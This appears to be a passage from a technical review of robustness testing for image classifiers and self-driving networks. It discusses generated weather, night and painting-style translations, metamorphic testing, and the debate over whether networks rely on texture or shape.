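
### Where the classifiers failed

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of them, averaged over all 14 changes. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

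| Classifier | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 2 | δ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| CLIP (large) | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

CLIP matches the weakest of the other classifiers at the lowest strength and outperforms all of them at the highest, so a test at a single strength could rank it near the bottom or at the top. Its lead may be partly artificial, because the filter uses CLIP to choose which pictures to keep. Rankings also changed within individual styles, such as paintings, where ViT lost less accuracy than the other classifiers at low strength but more at high strength.

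For each starting picture, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the failure point, the lowest tested strength at which the classifier gives a wrong label. Failures in snow increased gradually with strength. In cartoon style, most failure points were around δ = 1.5, possibly because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". If so, some of these errors come from ambiguous labels, since a drawing of a fox could reasonably be labeled as either a fox or a comic book. In painting style, ConvNeXt's failures increased abruptly at δ = 1.5, while DeiT3's increased more gradually. Strength was tested in steps of 0.5, so the exact failure point could lie anywhere between the recorded strength and the one tested before it.

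Dünkel and colleagues gave each network a single score by dividing its total rise in error by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier. A lower score means a smaller loss from the changes. VMamba, a network built on state-space models, scored 0.574, followed by DeiT3 at 0.610, ConvNeXt at 0.686, ResNet-152 at 0.790 and ViT at 0.926. ViT and DeiT3 are transformers of similar size that differ mainly in their training, yet their scores are almost as far apart as any two on the list. When the researchers corrected for accuracy on unaltered pictures, ConvNeXt ranked ahead of DeiT3. They also concluded that larger networks did better because they were more accurate on unaltered pictures, not because of size itself.

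Training ViT without labels before the usual supervised training also helped. Three such methods lowered its score from 0.926 to between 0.636 and 0.732. Supervised training on a larger labelled dataset lowered it to 0.722, slightly better than one of those methods and worse than the other two.

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs that includes bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images and generated pictures of the same ten object classes. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed around 95 per cent up to δ = 1.5 and began to fall at 2, most steeply in fog. Accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs was only 68.4 per cent, lower than at any generated strength. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather could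 also be too easy to classify. Only 24 of the real photographs were identified as foggy, so the comparison is weak evidence about fog in particular.

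## Weather and lighting tests made by translation

Dünkel and colleagues could score every picture they generated because the prompt determined its class. A tester who turns a dashcam frame into a snowy one usually has no correct answer to compare with, because nobody drove that road in that snow and recorded the right steering angle. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way of determining whether an output is correct.

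### Agreement in place of a correct answer

A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs when the correct outputs are unknown. Zhang and colleagues, who built DeepRoad, give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 37.4, but sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), and adding 2π to x must not change the result. Running the program on two related inputs can therefore expose a bug. For a steering network h and a translator G that adds snow to a road image x, h(G(x)) should equal h(x), because the snow doesn't change the road's shape.

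Exact equality is too strict for steering, since a slightly different angle can be just as safe. Zhang and colleagues count an inconsistency only if the two angles differ by more than a tolerance ε:

IB(h) = Σ f(|h(x) − h(G(x))| > ε)

The sum runs over all the frames x, and f is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Take three frames, with negative angles for steering left:

| Frame | Angle in clear weather | Angle in translated snow | Difference |
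|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2° | 9° | 7° |
| 2 | −5° | −27° | 22° |
| 3 | 12° | −31° | 43° |

With ε = 10° or 20°, the network has two inconsistencies. With ε = 30° or 40°, it has one.

The formula doesn't include the correct angle. If the correct angle for the third frame is −31°, the network was wrong in sunshine and right in snow, but the frame still counts as an inconsistency. A network that always steers straight ahead has no inconsistencies. Tian and colleagues avoided this in DeepTest by using the recorded angles, although their tolerance was looser for less accurate networks. A classifier needs no tolerance because two labels either match or don't. Yuan and colleagues also certify that labels match, for rain and fog.

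### Snow and rain from two videos

DeepRoad tested steering rather than classification, and it translated images with UNIT rather than CycleGAN. (Yu and Li did use CycleGAN, in *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*, to imitate a camera at high temperature.) Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) designed UNIT around a shared latent space in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. Each of the two domains has an encoder, which turns an image into a code z, a generator, which turns a code back into an image, and a discriminator, making six networks in all. A clear photograph and its rainy version should have the same code, so UNIT translates a clear photograph by using the clear encoder and then the rainy generator. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the code represents a scene with a car in front and trees behind, and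 the sunny generator makes the trees lush green while the rainy one makes them dark green.

Training combines three kinds of loss. A reconstruction loss requires each domain's encoder and generator to return the original image even after random noise has changed the code slightly. The adversarial and cycle losses work as in CycleGAN, except that the cycle loss has extra terms that keep the codes close to a standard distribution. If corresponding images share a code, every round trip returns the original image, so a shared latent space implies cycle consistency, but the reverse does not hold.

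The two encoders share the weights of their last layers, and the two generators share the weights of their first layers, to encourage corresponding images to get the same code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weight sharing alone does not guarantee this. The reshuffling argument for CycleGAN also applies here. Let m swap clear lorries with clear buses, and put m before the clear encoder and m⁻¹ after the clear generator. Reconstruction is still exact if it was exact before, and the distribution of codes is unchanged, but every clear lorry now becomes a rainy bus. As with CycleGAN, the architecture has to make such solutions unlikely.

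For snow, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a 29-minute YouTube video of a drive in Greenville, North Carolina. For rain, they took 1,000 frames from a video of more than an hour titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr", and removed by hand the frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. The clear frames came from two Udacity recordings of motorway driving, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. Because the snow and rain frames each came from a single video, UNIT could not separate the weather from other features specific to that video, such as the car, the camera and the time of day.

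The three steering networks tested came from the Udacity competition. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, and passes it to a convolutional network. Chauffeur combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one that takes in the previous 100 frames. The design of the third, Rwightman, is not public. The table gives the number of inconsistencies at each tolerance.

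| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent network, although both of the others had ranked above it in the competition. The test therefore showed a difference that accuracy in sunshine had not. The size of the difference depends on the tolerance, at least for Chauffeur, whose count of inconsistent predictions in snow falls by 87 per cent when the tolerance is raised from 10° to 40°.

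Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no recurrent network to make use of earlier frames, but I would not rule out a more awkward explanation.

DeepRoad translates each frame separately, so the texture of the snow can change from one frame to the next, and optical flow would register that flicker as movement. Autumn's count in rain is 5,279 at every tolerance, so no frame had a difference between 10° and 40°. A gradually worsening view of the road would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The network seems more likely to have switched to a completely different output on those frames.

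### Faults in the picture and real differences in driving

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their test, which is that they cannot control what the translator draws, so trees or cars may go missing. If a parked car disappears, the network no longer has to steer around it, and the correct steering angle changes. Hidden signals and generator artifacts can also change the network's output even when the scene looks right.

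Even with a perfect translator, the right action may depend on the weather. A careful driver in snow might follow the ruts left by other cars instead of the buried lane markings. Speed should change more than steering. DeepRoad did not test speed, and its relation would be wrong for speed because a network that correctly slowed the car in snow would fail. A tester could instead use a one-sided relation, for example that the car should go no faster in snow than in sunshine.

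The tolerance is a partial answer to the objection, since it allows for small differences that the weather justifies. Comparing networks on the same frames is a better answer. If missing cars had changed the correct angle in thousands of snowy frames, a good network should have changed its output in those frames too. Rwightman's output changed by more than 40° in only 14. So either Autumn was wrong in most of its 10,239 cases, or something in the translated frames, such as flicker, disturbed Autumn but not Rwightman. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

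The objection about the right action mostly does not apply to classifiers, because a lorry in snow is still a lorry, but the translator can still remove the lorry from the image.

Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) avoid learned translation in *A-BDD*, partly because, they argue, style transfer gives testers too little control over the intensity of the weather and someone has to check that it preserves the objects. They instead started with 1,820 clear daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. They wrote separate programs for seven effects, such as dense fog, puddles and rain streaks, and applied each at five intensities to produce 63,700 pictures. The fog program uses an estimated depth map, so distant objects fade more than near ones. Most of the effects barely alter or hide objects, so the original labels still apply. However, each new effect takes a good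 deal of programming, and the programs do not yet work well on night scenes.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

The conference version of DeepRoad adds a check for use on the road. If the camera's images are too unlike the network's training data, the system refuses to predict and advises the driver to take over. The check has three steps:

1. VGGNet, an image-recognition network, computes content features from one of its layers and style features from another. The style features measure which channels tend to be active together, which captures texture but not position.
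2. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, reduces these features to three numbers per image.
3. The program measures the distances from the new image to 600 training images and averages the 100 smallest. It rejects the image if the average is above a threshold.

With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all the rainy images, 85 per cent of the snowy ones and 21 per cent of the sunny ones. Without VGGNet's features, the bad-weather images could no longer be separated from the training images.

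The check rejected a fifth of sunny images, which would be a nuisance in a real car. The rainy and snowy images came from YouTube, apparently from the same two videos, so the check may have responded to the camera or the road as much as to the weather. It also compresses 600 new images together, so it cannot be applied to the first snowy frame alone. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on real images. Running it on UNIT's snowy images would have shown whether they were about as far from the training data as real snowy images are.

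### Simulated terrain without labels

A translator can also supply the starting image for a metamorphic test instead of the change under test. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) uses CycleGAN this way. Its method, ORBIT, tests a network that labels each pixel of a Mars photograph as soil, sand, bedrock or rock. A simulator draws the terrain, CycleGAN makes the drawing look like a photograph, and a search algorithm varies the rover's position and orientation to find scenes that the network handles badly. The translation is from simulation to reality, not between weather conditions, but the experiment measures what a tester loses by working without labels.

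Many space simulators can draw terrain but cannot label which pixels are rock, so ORBIT compares the network's labels for a picture with its labels for the mirror image. The two sets of labels should match once one is flipped, and ORBIT searches for scenes where they overlap little. Both pictures contain CycleGAN's artifacts, so a mismatch means that the network mislabelled at least one of them, whatever CycleGAN did to the terrain, but the network might not make the same mistake on Mars. Attaoui and Pastore also tried three other scores for the search: how much the labels change when noise is added to the picture, how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training images, and how much its predictions vary when random neurons are switched off.

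The alternative to CycleGAN was Pix2PixHD, which learns from pairs to turn a label map into a photograph. This makes its pictures more likely to match the labels, but the simulator has to provide the label map. Attaoui and Pastore built a simulator that provides one, so they could compare the two methods. They trained CycleGAN on 15,453 simulated images and 16,064 real ones, and ran each version of the search ten times. The table gives the median search score, where lower means the search found harder scenes, and the network's median IoU on real Mars photographs after retraining on the images found, where higher is better.

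| What the search measures | Score, Pix2PixHD | Score, CycleGAN | IoU, Pix2PixHD | IoU, CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Noise | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Unusual activity | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neurons switched off | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

CycleGAN did about as well as the paired method on both measures. Its images were slightly less varied, with a median distance to the nearest other image of 12.75, compared with 12.94 for the mirroring search. The network's IoU was 0.44 before retraining and 0.47 after further training on real photographs alone. An earlier method that used the correct labels both to make the pictures and to guide the search reached 0.53, about 0.02 higher than was achieved without labels.

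The comparison does not include the most direct measure, the network's accuracy on CycleGAN's pictures. Attaoui and Pastore could not use it because the pictures might not match the simulator's labels. For instance, the search might turn the rover towards a small rock, and CycleGAN might not draw it. They concluded that both translators led to the same areas by grouping the simulator's label maps for the scenes that the searches found. This grouping did not use the translated pictures, so CycleGAN could have left out the same rock every time without affecting the result. The retraining is better evidence about whether the pictures matched the labels. If the labels used for retraining came from the simulator, as seems likely, pictures that often contradicted them would probably have made the network worse.

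### CycleGAN-Turbo

Small objects matter even more on the road, where a distant car may cover only a few pixels. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (Parmar, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced CycleGAN-Turbo, which combines CycleGAN's objective with Stable Diffusion Turbo, a large pretrained generator that makes an image from a text prompt in one step instead of many. The same network translates in both directions, and a caption such as "Driving in the night" sets the direction. Training leaves most of the weights unchanged and adjusts the first layer of the central network, some added connections and LoRA adapters. The cycle loss adds LPIPS to the usual L1 difference, and the discriminators are built on CLIP.

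Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. Its encoder divides the width and height by eight and outputs four channels, which leaves 48 times fewer values than in the original colour image. Parmar and colleagues found that this compression lost street signs, lettering and distant cars. They added skip connections, which carry detail from four stages of the encoder to the matching stages of the decoder, and the cars and signs then remained in their example pictures. This partly addresses the worry about missing objects. The whole translation takes about 0.3 seconds.

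### Filling a gap in a test set

A buyer choosing between two networks may have a test set with almost no night pictures. Hashemi and colleagues, at the software company Kitware, asked whether translated night pictures would lead the buyer to the same choice as real ones. They used two collections of pictures. The first, from wildlife cameras, had 864 day and 100 night pictures, and the task was to say whether an animal was present. The second, from BDD100K, had 1,000 day and 100 night pictures, and the task was to detect objects on the road. At night, the wildlife cameras switch to grey infrared images, while the road scenes stay in colour but become dark, with harsh lights.

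Hashemi and colleagues first used an image-text network to sort the pictures into day and night. It identified the night pictures with 95 per cent precision and recall for the wildlife cameras and 98 per cent for the roads. They then trained a CycleGAN-Turbo translator for each collection and turned every day picture into a night one. Training required real night pictures, but these did not need labels. Each translated picture keeps the label of its day version, so a tester can measure a network's accuracy as well as check whether its predictions match between the two versions.

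Before adding the pictures to the test set, they made three checks on the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images internally:

- Drift is the difference between two groups of embeddings, here the translated and the real night pictures. Lower is better.
- Coverage is the radius of the smallest sphere around an image that takes in 20 neighbours. A smaller radius means that the test set has more images like that one.
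- Completeness divides the space of embeddings into boxes and gives the share that contain at least one image. Higher is better.

The table compares adding the original day pictures to the real night pictures with adding the translated ones.

| Collection | Pictures added | Drift | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Day | 0.290 | 3.342 | 0.259 |
| Wildlife cameras | Translated night | 0.104 | 3.115 | 0.335 |
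| Roads | Day | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.582 |
| Roads | Translated night | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.616 |

The translated pictures do better on all three checks, of which drift is the most informative. Adding pictures of any kind can only shrink the spheres around the real night pictures and fill empty boxes, so the coverage and completeness results are meaningful only when compared with those for the day pictures.

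### Choosing between two networks

For each task, Hashemi and colleagues trained one network on day pictures alone and another on day and night pictures, with no translated pictures in either training set. They used F1 to score the networks on the wildlife camera task and mean average precision on the road task. Mean average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

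| Task | Trained on | Real day | Translated night | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | Day | 0.711 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| Wildlife cameras | Day and night | 0.694 | 0.452 | 0.445 |
| Roads | Day | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.354 |
| Roads | Day and night | 0.517 | 0.411 | 0.411 |

The scores on translated night images are within 0.03 of those on real night images. This answers the objection about faulty translations more directly than inspecting the pictures could, because the scores are what a tester wants to know. However, these are average scores, and a network could still fail on different individual pictures.

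On the original test sets, the wrong network scored higher. For the wildlife pictures, the network trained only on day scored 0.705 and the other network 0.694. With translated night pictures added, the scores were 0.591 and 0.642, close to the 0.603 and 0.645 on a test set with enough real night pictures. For the roads, the day-only network led by 0.005 on the original set, but trailed by 0.014 with translated pictures and by 0.016 with real ones. Hashemi and colleagues call the margins significant, but the road margins are small and are reported without error bars.

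They also swapped the two translators, which turned the road scenes into grey infrared pictures and the wildlife scenes into dark colour ones. For the wildlife cameras, the networks scored 0.282 and 0.341 after the swap, and the gap between them shrank from 0.352 to 0.059. The right network still scored higher, but a tester relying on these scores would have badly underestimated how much night training matters.

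On the roads, the swap barely changed the scores, which were 0.366 and 0.409. Yet drift had risen to 0.949, worse than for the untranslated day pictures, so the check would have rejected pictures that gave nearly the right answer. Coverage was 0.298, still better than for the day pictures. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the checks detect changes to the whole image but miss the fine detail that object detection depends on. Any translation that removes enough colour and contrast may lower a detector's score by about this much, in which case the close match on the roads is weaker evidence for the correct translator than it seems.

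They suspect that the translator's limited resolution still washes out some detail. They name SDXL Turbo as its base model, whereas Parmar and colleagues used Stable Diffusion Turbo 2.1. Daytime shadows are also hard to remove, because the cycle loss penalizes the translator when the return translation fails to restore them.

### Rain and snow

Rain and snow gave weaker results than night. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the procedure on BDD100K with 1,000 clear pictures and 100 rainy or snowy ones. The image-text network found the rainy pictures with 78 per cent precision and 72 per cent recall. For snow, where they asked it to distinguish winter from summer, precision and recall were both 79 per cent. Some pictures tagged as daytime showed night, which further complicated the results.

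The real bad-weather pictures differed from the clear ones in details such as umbrellas, wet roads and bare trees, while the translated ones often had only a darker sky and overall tone. The checks did not work with a general-purpose network, which represented clear and rainy scenes too similarly because both contained the same kinds of objects. Hashemi and colleagues therefore switched to a network trained to recognise weather. With that network, translation cut drift from 0.400 to 0.062 for rain and from 0.246 to 0.036 for snow.

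Hashemi and colleagues are encouraged that the network registered a change that people could hardly see, but this could equally be a reason for caution. FID, which relies on a general-purpose network, improved by only about 10 per cent, from 109.7 to 98.3 for rain and from 111.2 to 100.4 for snow. A grey sky can be enough for a weather recogniser to label a translated image as rainy, while a detector in real rain has to cope with reflections on the road and pedestrians under umbrellas. Hashemi and colleagues argue that subtle weather matters less for testing because it affects the embeddings less. But an umbrella can hide a pedestrian while changing very little of the picture, and they did not test whether translated rain or snow would lead a buyer to choose the right detector.

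## Painting styles and reliance on texture

Unlike adding rain to a photo, translating it into a painting style replaces the surface texture of the objects in it. In an imitation Monet, fur, tarmac and leaves all become dabs of paint, while the outlines of the cat, the road and the tree stay roughly where they were. Painting styles can therefore be used to test whether a classifier still recognises an object when its local texture changes but its shape does not. A network that identifies cats mainly by their fur should do badly.

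### Two ways to paint a photograph

Neural style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016, combines one photograph with one style picture. It passes both through an image-recognition network, then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step. The goal is for the new picture to produce features like the photograph's at each position, and to activate the network's channels together in the same combinations as the style picture does.

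AdaIN (adaptive instance normalization), a faster method from 2017, needs only one pass. As Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, describe it, AdaIN matches the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features. For each channel, with values f in the photograph and s in the style picture, it computes

new f = σ(s) × (f − μ(f)) / σ(f) + μ(s)

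If f is (2, 4, 6) and the painting's channel has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the new values are about (0.4, 1, 1.6). The pattern across the picture stays the same, but the mean and standard deviation now come from the painting. A decoder network turns the new features back into an image.

CycleGAN learns the style of the whole collection it trains on, such as a set of Monets, and needs no style image after training. Given a thousand paintings as style images, AdaIN can produce a thousand versions of one photograph, whereas an ordinary CycleGAN translator produces only one.

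The two tools also make labels unreliable in different ways. Style transfer keeps the photograph's feature pattern, but a strong texture can hide the object's shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) shows a keyboard that nobody could recognise under elephant skin. CycleGAN can instead change the class or hide the evidence of the original class in a faint signal. Its Monet translator was trained on landscapes, so its effect on an indoor object such as an oven is hard to predict.

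### A cat in elephant skin

The best-known experiment on texture, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), used the slower method. The researchers started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles, all of which four networks had classified correctly. They then merged objects with textures to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

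The published shares count only answers that named the class of either the shape or the texture, such as "cat" or "elephant" for a cat with an elephant's skin. People gave the shape's class in 95.9 per cent of these answers. The networks gave it in less than half: 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people on these too, but they had never trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures. The researchers then merged two photographs to keep the image more natural. A painting test is ambiguous in the same way, because a classifier may fail on a painted cat either because the fur texture is gone or because the whole picture is unlike its training images.

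### Doubts about the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in the design. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of shape. The transfer applied texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

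The images are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues found that when all of ImageNet's labels were available, convolutional networks named the shape's class for only 4 per cent of the images and the texture's class for 21 per cent. When the choice was limited to the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. These results imply shape shares of 16 and 40 per cent respectively, so much of the apparent bias depends on which labels are allowed. The share also does not reflect overall accuracy, since a network with 8 per cent accuracy on shape and 2 per cent on texture gets the same score as one with 80 and 20.

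Burgert and colleagues weakened or removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that keeps edges. They also tested pictures with the colour removed. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained. The two ResNet-50 networks differ only in how they were trained.

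| Viewer | Shuffled, 3×3 | Shuffled, 6×6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The fine shuffle did by far the most damage, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measures, a typical smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 still lost a fifth of its accuracy under this mild smoothing, while people lost almost none. The experiment is good evidence that local shape matters and that training can reduce the dependence on it, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

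Classifiers should sometimes rely on texture. In the same study, networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs, probably because a field or a housing estate has no distinctive outline. Translating such an image into a painting style changes its content, so it would not be a fair test of these networks.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with separate pictures for each cue. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberries, test texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct label first among all its labels, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Texture's share of the combined score for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. However, Kim and colleagues chose classes that both people and networks recognise easily, so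 a balanced result is partly due to that choice. The separate scores are more useful than the share because they show that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at using both cues.

### Training on painted photographs

If networks use texture because it is enough to classify ordinary photographs, making texture useless should force them to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, in which AdaIN gives each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. They used AdaIN partly because it is fast and partly so that training and test images would be stylized by different methods.

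Stylization removes most of the useful texture. A network that sees only patches of 9×9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0 per cent of stylized ones, even after training on them. A full ResNet-50 reached 92.9 per cent on ordinary photographs and 79.0 per cent on stylized ones.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape share on the cue-conflict images from 22 to 81 per cent. Part of that rise may have little to do with recognising shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the score of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training did. A network that had only learned to ignore the background could therefore look more sensitive to shape.

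The effects on other tasks don't depend on that score. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its mean average precision when the network is reused in an object detector.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7 | 75.1 |

The last network also trained for longer than the first, so its gain of 0.6 points in accuracy may not come from the paintings. The gain in detection is larger. Training on both kinds of image also cut the error on ImageNet-C, a set of artificial corruptions, from 76.7 to 69.3 on a scale that weights each corruption by its difficulty. The network improved on snow, frost and fog, among other corruptions, although it had trained on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that rain and snow disturb texture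 more than shape. If so, training on paintings could help a classifier in bad weather.

The styles may not need to come from paintings. Lin and colleagues trained networks on photographs together with stylized copies, taking the styles from paintings or from other photographs. They used AdaIN and two other transfer methods on a collection of 10,000 pictures of objects and one of 120,000 pictures of materials such as wood or glass. Styles from photographs made the networks more robust to image corruptions on both collections. On the larger one, photograph styles worked as well as painting styles and sometimes better.

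Variety seems to matter more. When Lin and colleagues took each style from a photograph of the same class, the benefit shrank for AdaIN and one other method. The third method's benefit hardly changed, possibly because its decoder had been trained to imitate paintings and did so regardless of the style picture.

Training on real paintings also made a network more robust on photographs. Lin and colleagues trained it on both, with a separate final layer for each. A painter may render a giraffe carefully and leave the trees behind it vague, whereas style transfer treats both alike. Networks learned different things from real paintings and from stylized photographs, so passing a test on one doesn't guarantee passing a test on the other.

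### Searching for the worst style

AdaIN's statistics can also be searched directly, without any style picture. Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, added a layer called AdvBN to the middle of a classifier. During training, it changes each channel to

new f = a × (f − μ) + b × μ

and chooses a and b to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, the channel (2, 4, 6) becomes (7, 8, 9). (The actual layer computes μ over a batch of images.) The search takes six steps of 0.2 and keeps a and b within 1.1 of their starting value of 1, so it can flatten a channel completely or double its contrast. The later layers then train on the altered features alongside the normal ones.

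The table gives corruption error (lower is better) and accuracy on sketches and on Stylized-ImageNet. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Corruption error | Sketches | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 73.8 | 26.9 | 10.4 |
| AdvBN | 72.7 | 27.9 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 28.5 | 11.2 |
| AugMix and AdvBN | 64.6 | 28.7 | 13.6 |

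AdvBN beats stylized training here without using any paintings, but the comparison probably isn't with the best stylized network. An accuracy of 10.4 per cent is very low for a network trained on stylized images, and its score of 73.8 is worse than the 69.3 that Geirhos and colleagues reported for joint training. Wu and colleagues may have tested the version that finished its training on ordinary photographs and lost much of what it had learned. Every network in the table misclassifies more than 85 per cent of the stylized images.

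A decoder can turn AdvBN's altered features into pictures, which would let a tester inspect the worst styles. In one example, a zebra has lost its stripes. People might still call it a zebra, but if the classifier has to tell zebras from horses, AdvBN's search has removed content.

### Same label, different evidence

Most painting tests compare only the labels before and after the change. *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2022) also compares the parts of the image that led to each label. In its opening example, a network recognises a hummingbird by its head and body. After the picture is rotated, the network still labels it a hummingbird, but relies on a flower with a similar outline. An ordinary metamorphic test would count this as a pass.

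Their method uses DeepLIFT to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the label. It keeps the pixels with high contributions, joins neighbouring ones into regions and discards isolated specks. It then measures the overlap between the regions for the original and the changed image, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). To find out which differences matter, the researchers asked 15 doctoral students to compare pairs of regions. The students almost always judged them different when the overlap was below 0.2.

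Across all the changes the researchers tried, including blur, rotation and weather filters, only about 1.5 per cent of the altered images got a new label. Of the rest, 20 to 30 per cent had an overlap below 0.2. Style transfer, with 72,521 styles, was unusual because the overlap never rose much above 0.8, even when the label stayed the same. They take this as evidence that networks rely on texture.

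That conclusion is less certain than the count of changed labels. Repainting alters every pixel, so DeepLIFT's estimates could shift even for a network that uses only shape. Relying on different parts of the image may also be appropriate, for example if the brushwork has blurred a bird's eye but left its beak clear. The researchers suggest requiring an overlap of 0.8 in safety-critical uses, because no image whose label changed had a higher overlap. But many images below 0.8 kept the right label, and this rule would flag them all.

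Yuan, Pang and Wang call their tool "general style-transfer" and do not describe it as CycleGAN, so their results are not direct evidence about CycleGAN's painting styles. There is little such evidence, and the closest case is GCert, which compares certified robustness to style changes with robustness to other changes. Most of what is known about classifiers and painting styles comes from style transfer, which degrades images in its own ways.

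### Current models

Training with language seems to reduce reliance on texture. In the suppression experiment by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP came closest to people on both shuffles and on smoothing. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still classify mostly by texture when it conflicts with shape, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Its test images, like those in the original test, combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, so some of the doubts about that test may apply here.

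Multimodal models, which can answer questions about images, rely on shape more than the older networks do but less than people do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape shares from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent for these models on the original cue-conflict images. Changing the instructions varied the share only between 49 and 72 per cent. The models included GPT-4V and the first Gemini, which are now several generations old.

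*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) used images that combine the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object in 79.5 per cent of their valid answers. Two Gemma 4 models did so in 42.1 and 44.1 per cent, Qwen3.5-9B in 55.8 and InternVL3.5-8B in 60.4. This suggests that these models still weigh fine detail more heavily than people do, but it is only indirect evidence about texture, because fine detail also includes sharp edges.

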